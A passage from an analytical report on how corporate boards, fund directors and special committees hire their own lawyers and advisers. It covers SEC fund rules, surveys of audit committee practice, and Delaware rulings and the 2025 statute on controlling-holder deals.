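Many of the objections were practical. Twenty-four commenters feared that directors would have to drop lawyers they already used. Twenty-eight pointed out that a merger between law firms or financial companies could suddenly disqualify a lawyer, and twenty thought the definition would leave too few candidates. Eighteen, including the American Bar Association and the Investment Company Institute (the funds' trade association), expected lawsuits over the directors' choice. Seventeen warned that a strict test might discourage directors from hiring a lawyer at all. This last objection seems the most serious, since the rule allowed directors to go without one.

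Twenty-three commenters, including the New York City and Philadelphia bar associations, argued that the states' rules of legal ethics already ensured counsel's independence. The SEC answered that under those rules the lawyer assesses the conflict before informing the client, and that the details vary from state to state. It wanted the directors to have the facts and judge for themselves.

Twenty commenters also observed that the SEC had not cited any abuses. The SEC replied that some independent directors relied on lawyers who also represented the adviser or did substantial work for it. This showed that conflicts existed, but not that they had led to bad advice. The SEC also gave advisers a self-interested reason to accept the rule. In two lawsuits over advisory fees in the 1980s, the courts had treated the directors' use of their own lawyer as evidence in the defendants' favour.

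The final text was less strict. It replaced "so limited" with "sufficiently limited", which the SEC said would give directors somewhat more latitude, and it required only that the lawyer's earlier work be "unlikely" to do harm. The SEC kept administrators and sub-advisers (firms that manage part of a fund's investments for the main adviser) in the definition, but said directors could worry less about an administrator that only did routine tasks.

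The Bar Association, the Institute and 15 other commenters asked for a rule under which directors would consider a lawyer's conflicts and then decide whether the lawyer could be impartial, however extensive the conflicting work was. The SEC gave directors less discretion than that. For compensation committees, Congress chose something close to the commenters' proposal in 2010.

The paperwork has turned out to be light, by the SEC's own estimate. The SEC estimated in its 2023 notice that directors of about 970 funds need to make the determination each year, and that recording it takes 45 minutes per fund. The estimate excludes the cost of finding a new lawyer, which was one of the commenters' concerns.

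### Employees as well as advisers

Starting in late 2003, the SEC brought a series of cases over abusive trading in fund shares. Some investors had placed orders after the day's price was fixed and still received that price. Others had traded rapidly in and out of funds at the expense of long-term holders, sometimes by arrangement with the adviser. The SEC found, for example, that the adviser Alliance Capital Management had let selected investors trade this way in exchange for keeping other money in its funds.

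In July 2004 the SEC responded with five more conditions for funds that use the Exemptive Rules. The chairman and at least 75 percent of the directors had to be independent. The board had to assess its own performance every year, and the independent directors had to meet by themselves every quarter. The fifth, now in rule 0-1(a)(7)(vii), requires the fund to authorize its independent directors to hire employees and to retain the advisers and experts they need for their work. The wording was still the same in July 2026.

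The fund rule lists employees separately from advisers and experts, so "employees" presumably means people on a payroll. The audit committee rule probably does not authorize committees to hire employees. The fund rule also gives the power to the independent directors as a group, so they do not need to form a committee to use it.

The SEC expected employees to help directors with matters outside the directors' expertise, including some recurring work. Under one Exemptive Rule, for example, a fund may buy newly issued securities from a group of underwriters that includes a broker affiliated with the adviser. The board must determine every quarter that the purchases followed its procedures, and the SEC suggested that directors might need staff to help with reviews of this kind. Employing someone for a quarterly task makes more sense than briefing a law firm each time.

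Staff might also have helped in the trading scandals. Cynthia Glassman and Paul Atkins, two SEC commissioners who dissented from parts of the 2004 rules, noted that nobody had told the boards in these cases about the trading arrangements. A lawyer who waits for directors to ask questions is little help with a practice they have never heard of. An employee who could review the trading records might have found the arrangements, although the rule does not give such an employee the right to see the adviser's records.

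The rule also has no provision on funding. Independent directors who form a majority of the board can generally vote to pay their staff from the fund's assets, which means the investors bear the cost. The adviser may also pay the directors' lawyer, and the SEC does not consider the lawyer to represent the adviser just because of that payment. Funds often share a liability insurance policy with their adviser, and many of these policies used to exclude lawsuits between the people they insured. One of the 2001 amendments requires shared policies under the SEC's exemption to cover an independent director whom the adviser sues.

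The SEC's staff could not identify any cost of authorizing directors to hire employees, because boards typically had this authority under state law already and the rule did not require them to use it. Commenters agreed that the authority already existed but thought the amendment useful. The amendment probably changed the law little, and its main use may be to prevent an adviser from arguing that hiring staff is outside the directors' role.

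### What the courts struck down

All five commissioners supported the conditions on employees and advisers, self-assessment, and separate meetings. The 75 percent and independent chairman requirements passed three to two. Glassman and Atkins argued that an independent chairman would probably need staff, and that the majority had ignored the cost to investors. They accused the majority of "tortured logic and circular reasoning" for replying that directors could already hire staff but did not have to.

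The US Chamber of Commerce, a business association that invested in funds and had fund advisers among its members, sued over these two conditions. In June 2005, a federal appeals court held in *Chamber of Commerce v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Ginsburg, 2005) that the SEC had the authority to impose them. The 1940 Act lets the SEC attach conditions to exemptions, and one of the Act's purposes is to control conflicts of interest inside funds. None of the known abuses had involved a transaction under the Exemptive Rules, but the court accepted that the SEC could act as a precaution.

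The SEC lost on procedural grounds because it had not properly estimated the cost of the two conditions or considered the dissenters' alternative of requiring funds to disclose prominently whether their chairman was independent. The court agreed with the dissenters that the majority's reply on staff costs missed the point, since a board's legal authority to hire staff has no bearing on whether a chairman who knows less about the fund will need to hire them. The SEC could at least have estimated the cost for a single fund.

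The court sent the case back to the SEC, which reaffirmed both conditions eight days later, the day before its chairman was due to leave. The SEC now had cost estimates, such as $4,779 to $37,500 a year per fund for the directors' pay needed to meet the 75 percent requirement. But the estimates relied on an industry survey that the SEC had not put out for public comment. The Chamber sued again, and in April the same court held in the second *Chamber of Commerce v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rogers, 2006) that relying on the survey without seeking comment was unlawful. The court vacated the two conditions but delayed the effect of its ruling for 90 days so that the SEC could ask for comments on the costs.

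The authority to hire employees and advisers survived because the Chamber had not challenged it. The annual self-assessment and quarterly meetings also survived, and the 2001 condition on lawyers was never at issue. An outline of fund directors' duties by the law firm K&L Gates (2012) lists the three surviving 2004 requirements along with the 2001 conditions, including the simple majority of independent directors. In July 2026, the eCFR still included the requirements for 75 percent independent directors and an independent chairman, twenty years after the court vacated them.

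### A compliance officer whom the board must approve

Rule 38a-1, which the SEC adopted in December 2003, is more demanding. It requires every fund, including those that don't use the Exemptive Rules, to have written policies for complying with the securities laws and a chief compliance officer to administer them.

The board, including a majority of the independent directors, must approve the choice of this officer and the officer's pay. Removing the officer requires the same approval. At least once a year, the officer must give the board a written report and must meet the independent directors without the adviser's executives. The rule also forbids people at the fund and the adviser to coerce or mislead the officer.

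Ginsburg described the compliance rule and the 2004 conditions as two steps. The compliance officer would tell the directors what the adviser was doing, and the conditions would enable the directors to use that information.

Like a board's own technical staff, the officer works continuously, reports directly to the board and does not depend on management alone for the job. But the board only has to approve the officer, so the adviser can propose the candidate. Since a fund usually has no employees, the officer may well be on the adviser's payroll, with colleagues and career prospects there. The board's control over pay and dismissal reduces the officer's dependence on the adviser but does not remove it. The officer's job is also limited to legal compliance, so the directors must still judge whether the adviser picks good investments or charges too much.

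### The three sets of rules compared

The table covers the people directors may choose to hire for themselves. It leaves out the compliance officer because a fund must have one whether or not its directors want help.

| | Audit committee | Compensation committee | Independent fund directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be hired | Independent lawyers and other advisers | Pay consultants, lawyers and other advisers | Employees, advisers and experts |
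| Who pays | The company, in the amount the committee sets | The company, in the amount the committee sets for "reasonable compensation" | Normally the fund, but the rule has no funding clause |
| Is independence defined? | No | No, but the committee must consider six factors before choosing most advisers | Yes, for lawyers only |
| Are employees covered? | Probably not | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Sanction | Delisting, after a chance to fix the breach | Delisting, after a chance to fix the breach | Loss of the exemptions, so that transactions relying on them may break the 1940 Act |

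## How often the power is used: charters, filings and surveys

Nearly every audit committee at a listed US company has the power to hire its own advisers, but there seems to be no published count of how many do so in a given year. The closest evidence comes from two surveys of audit committee members. In 2021, 35 percent of respondents said their committee had met no specialist from outside management in the previous twelve months, and in 2022, 20 percent said so. Meeting a specialist is much easier than hiring one, so committees probably use the power less often than these surveys suggest. Compensation committees' use of pay consultants is easier to see, because companies have to disclose it.

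### What charters show

Charters are easy to find. Item 407 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's disclosure rules for company filings, requires a company to state whether its audit, compensation and nominating committees have charters and whether shareholders can read them on its website.

Close to 100 percent of audit committee charters likely contain a clause authorizing the committee to hire advisers, but this is little evidence of how often committees use the power. The NYSE and Nasdaq both require the charter to cover the committee's responsibilities under Rule 10A-3, including its authority to hire advisers, so company lawyers routinely include the clause. A committee whose charter omitted it would still have the power, because the listing rule binds the company whatever the charter contains.

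The clause is a little more informative in the charter of a risk, safety or technology committee, because no outside rule requires it there, so somebody chose to include it. But a lawyer drafting a charter for a new committee may well copy the clause from the audit committee's charter, without any director having thought about hiring an engineer. A budget would be better evidence that the board expected the committee to hire somebody.

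### What companies have to disclose

Disclosure depends heavily on which committee does the hiring and what kind of adviser it hires.

| Adviser | What Item 407 requires the company to disclose |
|---|---|
| Pay consultant | The consultant's name, who engaged it, and what it was engaged to do |
| Lawyer for the compensation committee | Nothing |
| Firm that finds or assesses candidates for the board | What the firm did, if the company paid it |
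| Lawyer, accountant or engineer for the audit committee | Nothing |

For pay consultants, a company's filings must state whether the compensation committee or someone else hired them. If the consultant's firm also sold the company other services worth more than $120,000 that year, the company must generally disclose the fees for both the pay advice and the other services. It must also describe any conflict of interest and how it is handling the conflict. There are exceptions for consultants who only supply standard survey data or advise on plans open to all salaried employees.

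Large companies routinely name a pay consultant in their filings. Researchers disagree about whether consultants who also sell a company other services recommend higher pay for its executives.

Audit committees probably use their power less often than compensation committees do. A compensation committee takes up executive pay every year and has to defend its decision to shareholders. Much of what it needs is data on what other companies pay, which consultants sell. An audit committee already has the outside auditor for its yearly work and needs its own lawyer mostly when something unusual happens.

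Item 407 requires a yearly report in which the audit committee's members state, among other things, that they have discussed the accounts with management and the auditor, and whether they recommended including the accounts in the annual report. They need not mention advisers. The company must also publish what it paid the auditor, but not what the committee spent on its own lawyers.

Public filings mention an audit committee's lawyers mainly when something has gone wrong. A company that warns investors not to rely on its past accounts, or that misses a filing deadline because of an investigation, will often disclose that its audit committee has hired independent counsel. If a committee hires a firm and finds nothing wrong, there is usually no public record. The same is true when a director asks for a lawyer and gives up after management objects, unless the director resigns over it and the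 company has to report the disagreement. Someone who relied only on filings would conclude that pay consultants are very common and that audit committees hire lawyers only in scandals, but both impressions are partly due to the disclosure rules.

Some companies volunteer more than the rules require. The Center for Audit Quality's *Closing the Transparency Gap* describes a yearly review of what audit committees tell investors about their work. The review, in its twelfth year in 2025, covers the S&P 1500, an index of large, mid-sized and small US companies. Reviewers can count only what companies choose to publish. They could also count mentions of outside advisers, but a committee in a dispute with its finance chief is the least likely to volunteer anything.

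### Two surveys that asked about specialists

The Center for Audit Quality represents the firms that audit US public companies. It has surveyed audit committee members regularly with the accounting firm Deloitte since 2021, and the first two surveys included questions about outside specialists.

Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Practices Report* (2022) draws on responses from 246 audit committee members in August and September 2021. Most sat on the boards of large listed companies, and 69 percent of the companies had their main operations in the United States. Deloitte and the Center asked whether, in the past twelve months, the committee had "met with subject matter specialists outside of management" to get another view on at least one listed topic. Of the 222 who answered, 38 percent reported meetings with cybersecurity specialists, 27 percent reported meetings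 with finance or accounting specialists, and 35 percent reported no such meetings.

A year later the pollsters asked a smaller group almost the same question. Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Practices Report* (2023) gives the answers of 169 members surveyed from August to October 2022. Fifty-three percent had met finance or accounting specialists, 43 percent had met cybersecurity specialists, 20 percent had met none, and 3 percent didn't know.

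The share of committees that had met at least one outside specialist apparently rose from about 65 percent to 77 percent in a year. I give the rise some weight only because the finance figure nearly doubled.

 

The jump may simply reflect who replied, since both surveys went to the sponsors' own contacts, not to a random sample. The 2022 survey named ten topics instead of five, and a longer list can help respondents remember more, but finance and accounting were on both lists. A larger share of banks and insurers does not explain the jump either, since the figure for companies outside financial services was 52 percent.

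### What "met with" leaves open

A committee can meet a specialist without using its power to hire advisers. The 2022 report advises committees that want an outside view on cybersecurity to ask the external auditor, who is already under contract, or other advisers to present alongside the company's head of information security. A consultant whom management hired to test the company's defences, and who presents the results to the committee, would also count as a specialist from outside management. The adviser power is the power to choose, instruct and dismiss the adviser, and the question did not ask about any of these.

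The question could also miss real uses of the power. Legal advice was not on the list of topics, although the statute mentions lawyers before any other adviser. A member whose committee had hired a law firm to investigate a complaint might have ticked "compliance" (14 percent in 2022) or "other" (4 percent), or might not have thought of the firm as a subject matter specialist. The 77 percent is therefore not a strict upper limit on the share of committees that hired anybody, though it is very likely far above that share.

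Another question in the 2021 survey is a better measure of actual hiring than meetings are. It concerned steps that management or the board had taken over the past year to deter and detect fraud. Seventy-four percent of respondents reported updated controls for remote work, and 61 percent reported more attention from internal audit. Only 9 percent reported engaging forensic specialists, although 42 percent thought that changes during the pandemic had increased the risk of fraud. But the question did not separate the board's hires from management's, and management may have made most of them.

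The same survey also provides some evidence on how committees choose the auditor, the one outside professional they all have. When the audit firm's lead partner for the company was being selected, 34 percent of members said their committee interviewed a final candidate whom management had recommended, 19 percent said it ratified management's recommendation, and 30 percent said it interviewed all the candidates. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and choosing a partner is not the same as choosing a firm. Still, at a good many companies management plays a large part in a choice that the committee could make alone. Committees may well pick their lawyers in the same way when relations with management are good.

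### The surveys that did not ask

The sponsors then dropped the question. Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Practices Report* (2024) publishes 20 questions answered by up to 266 members in late 2023, and none is about outside advisers. The text twice suggests that committees might want an outside adviser on cybersecurity. The 2025 edition, with 237 respondents, publishes 14 questions, and none is about outside advisers either.

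In both reports, members said what would make committee meetings more effective. In the 2025 report, 40 percent chose better presentations and 29 percent chose better papers before the meeting, while 31 percent thought none of the suggestions would help. Members could also choose more discussion, better preparation or better management of the agenda, but the list did not include advice from someone other than management or the auditor. So the answers show that many members are dissatisfied with the information they get, but not whether they want it from somebody else.

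Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition* has the newest results, based on close to 250 responses. Its headline figures cover AI, the quality of discussion and the assessment of the auditor, but not how often committees hire advisers.

Other firms' surveys also emphasize committees' concerns, which do not show whether a committee has hired its own lawyers or experts. KPMG's *Global audit committee survey insights 2023* (2023) covers the broad trends that members thought would most affect their agendas. The takeaways from KPMG's *2025 Audit Committee Survey Insights* include cybersecurity, weaknesses at suppliers and the limited number of companies with sophisticated risk management. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covers about 600 directors of US public companies, deals with expertise, AI, cybersecurity, strategy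 and how boards assess themselves.

### Where committees look for outside help

The 2022 survey also covered the kinds of expertise the committee's own members had. Comparing those answers with the ones on outside specialists gives some idea of when committees seek outside help.

| Subject | Committees with a member who has expertise | Committees that met an outside specialist in the past year |
|---|---|---|
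| Finance and accounting | 93% | 53% |
| Enterprise risk | 75% | 17% |
| Operations | 73% | 8% |
| Compliance | 63% | 14% |
| Technology other than cybersecurity | 48% | 18% |
| Cybersecurity | 41% | 43% |
| Environmental and social matters | 32% | 30% |
| Climate | 11% | 8% |

The committee's workload seems to matter more than gaps in its knowledge, which alone would put finance near the bottom of the last column and climate near the top. Finance is the audit committee's main job. Cybersecurity and environmental reporting were among the top three priorities for the coming year, after the accounts, and relatively few committees had members who knew much about them. Enterprise risk was also a top priority, but three-quarters of committees thought they already had the expertise.

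The figure for technology is probably low because most audit committees don't oversee the subject and so have little reason to consult specialists on it. The full board oversaw digital transformation at 62 percent of the companies, and the audit committee did so at only 13 percent.

Committees now seem likely to seek help with AI. In the fifth edition, 82 percent of respondents described their oversight of AI as emerging or limited, and 70 percent named technology, including AI, as the skill most needed to make the committee more effective. Boards could also recruit directors with that skill, but many seem reluctant. In PwC's 2026 survey, 81 percent of directors rated a candidate's fit with the board's culture as very important, while 27 percent said the same of specialized expertise such as AI or cybersecurity. Yet among directors who wanted to replace a colleague, the share citing insufficient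 expertise rose from 21 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026.

A board that needs technical knowledge but won't recruit directors who have it must rely on management or buy advice. But the federal power to hire advisers may not help much with AI, because it belongs to the audit committee. In the 2025 report, the full board had primary oversight of AI at 58 percent of companies and the audit committee at 20 percent. The full board can hire any adviser, but only by a majority vote, often with the chief executive present.

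### Fund directors

The SEC estimates that the directors of about 970 mutual funds must review their lawyer's independence each year. This estimate includes only boards whose lawyers have recently worked for the adviser's side, so it leaves out other boards that have their own counsel.

The figure of 970 also appears to be an estimate, since it is one-third, rounded to the nearest fund, of the 2,909 funds that the SEC's staff assumed were using the Exemptive Rules. If the estimate is roughly right, at least 30 percent of all funds had independent counsel, and the true share could be far higher. Commenters feared that directors would have to drop their existing lawyers, which also suggests that many directors already had counsel.

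Fund disclosures should provide better evidence. Funds have to explain publicly why their directors approved the adviser's contract, and they often mention that the independent directors had their own counsel. A researcher could count these mentions, though the independent directors might have had counsel even if the fund did not mention it.

No one seems to have counted the fund boards that have hired employees. In 2004 the SEC's staff assigned no cost to the authority to hire them, so it did not need to forecast how many boards would use that authority. The lack of data is unfortunate because the rule granting the authority is the clearest legal precedent for staff who answer to directors.

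### Idle, held in reserve or a quiet threat

Few audit committees probably hire their own lawyers or experts in a typical year. This may be because directors would not use the power even when they should, or because they rarely need outside help. Members' confidence in their committees does not settle which explanation is right. In the 2022 survey, 92 percent thought their committee had the right mix of experience and skills, and in the 2025 report 97 percent agreed that members ask challenging questions. Enron's directors might have given similar answers in 2000, but confident members may also be right that they need no help.

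Another explanation is that the power is for emergencies, so low use in any one year is to be expected. If an audit committee had a 5 percent chance of hiring its own law firm each year, independent of other years, a survey of 169 members about the past twelve months would find only eight or nine cases, but about 40 percent of committees would hire a firm at least once in ten years. If this explanation is right, the low yearly rate is not an argument against the power, but most committees have little practice in managing their own advisers.

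The power may also work as a threat. A finance chief who knows that the committee can hire forensic accountants has a reason to answer its questions properly, in which case the committee never needs to hire them. This is plausible but very hard to test, because the committee hires no one whether the threat works or the power has no effect. There is also no good comparison group, since every listed company's audit committee has had the power for about twenty years. Small and foreign companies had to comply later than most others, so a researcher could compare them with the rest during the gap. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made many other changes at about the same time, and small companies differ from large ones in many other ways.

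All three explanations could be true of different companies. Telling them apart would require knowing what committees did when they had a reason to act, such as a serious complaint about the accounts or the sudden resignation of the auditor. If committees mostly hired their own advisers at those moments and rarely at others, the power would be an emergency tool. If they mostly left the matter to management's lawyers, it would be idle. If management produced documents it had withheld after a committee member mentioned hiring outsiders, that would be evidence that the power works as a threat.

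Committee minutes, engagement letters and invoices contain much of the information about how committees hire advisers, including who suggested the adviser and whether anyone objected, but companies keep these records confidential. Interviewing directors would be easier than getting access to them. The Center for Audit Quality's *Voices from the Audit Committee* (2026) draws on conversations with 27 directors about how to run better meetings. A similar project could ask directors whether they had ever hired an adviser against management's wishes, or wanted to and decided not to. Directors may be unwilling to admit that they decided not to, so the interviewers would have to promise anonymity.

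The SEC could get better figures by requiring each audit committee to report how many advisers it hired and what they cost. But investors might treat any number above zero as a sign of trouble, which would give committees a new reason not to hire anyone. The SEC could avoid most of this problem by publishing only industry totals, after a delay of a year or two.

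## Special committees in deals and lawsuits: court rulings and outcome studies

Delaware judges look closely at who advised a special committee, because an effective committee can earn the directors and the controlling holder lighter court review. From 2014 to 2025, a controlling holder who wanted the lightest review of a buyout had to let the committee choose its own advisers. A Delaware statute of March 2025 left out that condition. Court files show in unusual detail how some committees used their advisers, but large studies of deals have not established how much difference the advisers made.

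### What a good committee is worth in court

When a company makes a deal with an unrelated party, a Delaware judge normally defers to the directors' decision under the business judgment rule, as *Use of Special Committees in Conflict Transactions* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) explains. A shareholder who sues over such a deal will usually lose without a trial.

Judges are stricter when a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal, for example by selling the company something the shareholder owns. They then apply the "entire fairness" test, under which the defendants normally have to prove both a fair price and fair dealing, which covers how the deal was timed, negotiated, disclosed and approved. Using a committee of independent directors does not remove the test, because the controlling shareholder will still be in charge after the deal and the directors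 may fear retaliation if they refuse it.

Since 1994, however, a committee has been able to shift the burden of proof. In *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the shareholder who is suing must prove unfairness if a well-functioning committee of independent directors approved the deal, or if a majority of the other shareholders did so in an informed vote. (Lawyers call these other shareholders the minority, even when they hold more than half the shares.)

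The shift in the burden of proof rarely matters, because it decides a case only if the evidence on both sides is evenly balanced. Defendants wanted it anyway, so judges had to decide whether particular committees had functioned well, which led them to ask who had picked the lawyers and bankers.

### Tremont: advisers from the other side

In 1991 Harold Simmons controlled three companies. A trust for the Simmons family owned 90 percent of Valhi, which owned 44 percent of Tremont, a titanium producer, and most of NL Industries, which made white pigment. Valhi wanted to sell 7.8 million NL shares by year-end. The sale would save Valhi about $11.8 million in tax and let it take NL off its balance sheet. Two outside investors were not interested, and the bank Salomon Brothers told Valhi it would have to accept at least 20 percent below the market price because the shares would be hard to resell.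 Valhi instead offered the shares to Tremont, which had $100 million in spare cash.

Tremont formed a special committee of three outside directors, all of whom had earned money from Simmons's companies. Avy Stein, the committee's chairman, had received $10,000 a month as a consultant to NL, plus $325,000 in bonuses. Stein recommended a bank affiliated with his employer, and the committee hired it. Tremont's chief executive, who also ran NL and was not on the committee, signed the bank's contract. Tremont's general counsel, who held the same job at NL, suggested the committee's lawyer and checked the lawyer for conflicts. The lawyer had already worked on a debt offering by Valhi.

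The committee agreed to pay $11.75 a share, about 8 percent below NL's closing price of $12.75 that day. A shareholder, Alan Kahn, sued. The trial judge was uneasy about the advisers but found that they had done their professional duty, shifted the burden of proof to Kahn, and held the deal fair.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two. In *Kahn v. Tremont Corp*, Walsh (1997) wrote that the committee had not functioned independently, so the trial court had to decide fairness again, with the burden of proof on the defendants. Walsh's reasons included how the committee had found its advisers and how its three directors had conducted themselves. One director attended no meetings, and only Stein attended the sessions with the advisers. The dissenters thought the trial judge, who had heard six days of evidence, was better placed to assess the committee.

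The ruling on Salomon's advice best shows what a committee's own banker is for. Kahn argued that Valhi should have told the committee about the 20 percent discount. The court disagreed, because a seller at arm's length need not reveal the weakness of its position. The issue, in Walsh's words, was "whether an informed independent committee had a duty to discover it". A bank with no ties to Simmons might have asked other dealers what such a block of shares would fetch. At 20 percent below that day's closing price, Tremont would have paid $10.20 a share, or about $12 million less in total. That comparison overstates the loss somewhat, since Tremont also got rights that made the shares easier to resell.

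In *Tremont*, the trial judge found the price to be within the fair range, though at its edge, and the Supreme Court did not find it unfair. The case therefore does not prove that the advisers gave bad advice. The Supreme Court did hold that the defendants could not use this committee as evidence in their favour. A controlling shareholder therefore has a reason to stay out of the committee's choice of advisers, even when the shareholder's own candidates are competent.

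The same problem can arise without any suggestion from management. According to a Delaware Court of Chancery opinion on the cable company TCI's sale to AT&T, a special committee was considering a 10 percent premium for one class of TCI's shares in June 1998. The committee took advice on its legal duties from the lawyer for its bank, DLJ. A bank's lawyer represents the bank, which has its own interest in whether a deal goes through.

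### Southern Peru: good advice that the committee did not use

Southern Peru, a copper company listed in New York, had a committee that could hire its own advisers with company money, and it hired first-rate ones. The courts found that the company still overpaid by more than $1 billion.

In February 2004 Grupo México, which had 63 percent of the votes in Southern Peru, offered to sell the company its 99 percent stake in Minera, a Mexican mining company, for Southern Peru shares worth about $3.05 billion. Southern Peru was nearly free of debt, while Minera was in financial difficulty and had no market price.

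The board formed a special committee of four directors. Its resolution let the committee hire lawyers and financial advisers at the company's expense, on whatever terms the committee thought appropriate. But the committee's "duty and sole purpose" was to evaluate the proposal, and the resolution did not expressly allow it to negotiate or look at other deals.

The committee hired the law firm Latham & Watkins, the bank Goldman Sachs, Mexican lawyers and a mining consultancy, Anderson & Schwab. The consultants visited Minera's mines and revised the financial projections of Minera's managers, who worked for the seller. Using the managers' projections and its most generous assumptions about copper prices and interest rates, Goldman valued Minera at $3.05 billion, almost exactly the asking price. The consultants' revisions reduced that value by $640 million, to $2.41 billion. On its middle assumptions,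 Goldman valued Minera at only $1.7 billion.

Goldman presented these figures in June 2004, in a table that compared what Southern Peru would give with what it would get. It never showed the committee such a table again. Twelve days later, it used the same kind of calculation to estimate that Southern Peru was worth only $2.06 billion, about $1.1 billion less than its stock market price. One committee member testified that this "somewhat comforted" the committee. If Southern Peru's shares were overvalued, paying with them seemed less expensive. From then on, the committee compared the two companies and stopped asking what Minera was worth in cash.

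In October the committee agreed to pay 67.2 million shares, worth $3.1 billion. By the closing in April 2005 the shares were worth $3.75 billion, and Southern Peru's 2004 profits before interest, tax and depreciation were 37 percent above the figure Goldman had used. The committee could still have withdrawn its recommendation, which would have obliged one large shareholder to vote against the deal. One member telephoned Goldman to ask whether the deal was still fair, but the committee did not ask for a new analysis.

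After a trial in 2011, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company cases, ruled the deal unfair. It held that the committee had entered "the altered state of a controlled mindset" and originally awarded $1.26 billion (Sullivan & Cromwell, *In re Southern Peru Copper Corporation Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, 2011). The final judgment was $1.347 billion, or just over $2 billion with interest. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed it in *Americas Mining Corporation v. Theriault* (Holland, 2012).

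The committee's narrow mandate was part of the problem. The committee eventually negotiated, but the trial judge found its approach "stilted" because the members were unsure whether they were allowed to negotiate. They also never asked for permission to consider alternatives, such as having Grupo México buy Southern Peru instead. A committee that can only accept or reject one proposal gets little benefit from an adviser who could suggest a better one. The trial judge thought Goldman had adapted to this limit and helped its client rationalize the only option it was considering.

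Besides the mandate, another problem was that one committee member worked for a shareholder that wanted to sell its stake and needed Grupo México's cooperation to do so. The judge found that this made him less effective, but did not find that he acted in bad faith. One case cannot show whether a broader mandate would have been enough.

The defendants argued to the end that Goldman's method was right. Their expert witness said investors were assuming a copper price of $1.30 a pound, at which Minera would have been worth the money. The courts rejected this because nobody had used that figure at the time. Southern Peru's own public filings used 90 cents.

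The committee members paid nothing because the judge dismissed them from the case before trial. The company's certificate of incorporation protected directors from damages for mere carelessness, and there was no evidence of disloyalty. The judge held only Grupo México's subsidiary and the directors affiliated with the group liable. The ruling therefore gives a controlling holder a strong reason to want an effective committee, but gives the members a much weaker reason to make it effective.

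### M&F Worldwide: free choice of advisers becomes a condition

In June 2011 Ronald Perelman's holding company, which owned 43 percent of M&F Worldwide, offered to buy the rest for $24 a share. The shares had last closed at $16.96. Perelman's company promised at the outset not to go ahead without the approval of both a special committee and a majority of the other shareholders. It also encouraged the committee to hire its own lawyers and bankers.

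The board's resolution was much broader than Southern Peru's. It let the committee investigate, negotiate, hire any advisers it considered necessary or desirable, and reject the offer, and the board promised not to approve a deal without the committee's recommendation. The committee retained the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher and interviewed four banks before choosing Evercore. It met eight times in three months, according to Strine's (2013) trial court opinion. The final price was $25 a share, and 65.4 percent of the minority shares voted for the deal.

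Some shareholders sued, and the courts had to decide what a controlling holder earns by offering both protections together. Holland (2014), in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide Corp*, held that the business judgment rule applies to such a buyout if it meets six conditions:

- the controlling holder makes the deal depend on approval by both a special committee and a majority of the minority
- the committee is independent
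- the committee can choose its own advisers freely and can refuse the deal for good
- the committee takes proper care in negotiating a fair price
- the minority's vote is informed
- nobody coerces the minority

This was a far bigger reward than a shift in the burden of proof, because defendants who met the conditions could win without a trial. It also enforced the adviser power differently from the SEC's rules, which rely on the threat of delisting. In a buyout, the controlling holder had a financial reason to grant the power voluntarily, as did an aggrieved shareholder's lawyers to check that the committee had it.

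The third condition combines advisers with the right to refuse, which seems to be the lesson of *Southern Peru*. An adviser's opinion that the price is too low is of limited use to a committee that cannot reject the price. But the case did not test how freely a committee must be able to choose its advisers. The plaintiffs accepted that both firms were qualified and independent, although Willkie had recently represented another special committee at the same company. The lawyer in *Tremont* had also advised an earlier committee at a Simmons company. Such earlier work is probably harmless if the present committee chooses the adviser itself, and more suspicious if management's lawyer suggests the adviser.

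The Delaware Supreme Court's 2014 ruling in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* covered buyouts by controlling shareholders. It allowed business judgment review if the deal was conditioned from the start on approval by both an independent special committee and a majority of the minority shareholders. In 2024, the court held in *In re Match Group* that controlling shareholders needed both protections to get that review for other kinds of deals too. Company lawyers disliked this and several other decisions, and the legislature soon intervened.

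### What the 2025 statute requires

Delaware's governor signed Senate Bill 21 on March 25, 2025. It rewrote Section 144 of the General Corporation Law to give deals with controlling holders a "safe harbor". A court cannot block a qualifying deal or award damages because of a breach of fiduciary duty by the directors or the controlling holder. To qualify, most deals now need either a committee's approval or a vote of the disinterested shareholders. A going-private deal, in which a controlling holder buys out everyone else, needs both. Taft's *Delaware Revamps Corporate Law With Senate Bill 21* points out that this reverses *Match* except for going-private deals.

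The text of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (2025) sets these conditions for the committee:

- the board has expressly given it authority to negotiate the deal, or oversee the negotiation, and to reject it
- it has at least two members, and the board has determined that each of them is disinterested
- all members know the material facts, including the controlling holder's interest in the deal
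- a majority of its disinterested members approve or recommend the deal, in good faith and without gross negligence

The statute's safe-harbor conditions do not mention advisers, although *M&F Worldwide* required that the committee be free to choose its own. The legislature did keep that case's requirement that the committee have the power to refuse a deal, and it added an express power to negotiate, which the committee in *Southern Peru* lacked. Read literally, the statute could allow a controlling holder to propose the committee's law firm, and the committee to accept it, without losing the safe harbor.

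The timing of the protections also matters less now. Under *M&F Worldwide*, the controlling shareholder had to commit to both approvals at the start, so that it could not offer a shareholder vote late in the negotiation instead of a better price. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Delaware Passes Major Amendment to Its Leading General Corporation Law* (2025) notes that the safe harbors apply even if the deal did not depend on both approvals from the start.

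| Rule | Approval needed | Free choice of advisers | What the defendants gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lynch* and *Tremont* | Committee or minority vote | Judges consider who chose the advisers | The plaintiff must prove unfairness |
| *M&F Worldwide* | Committee and minority vote, promised at the start | Required | Business judgment review |
| 2025 statute, most deals | Committee or minority vote | Not mentioned | Safe harbor |
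| 2025 statute, going-private deals | Committee and minority vote | Not mentioned | Safe harbor |

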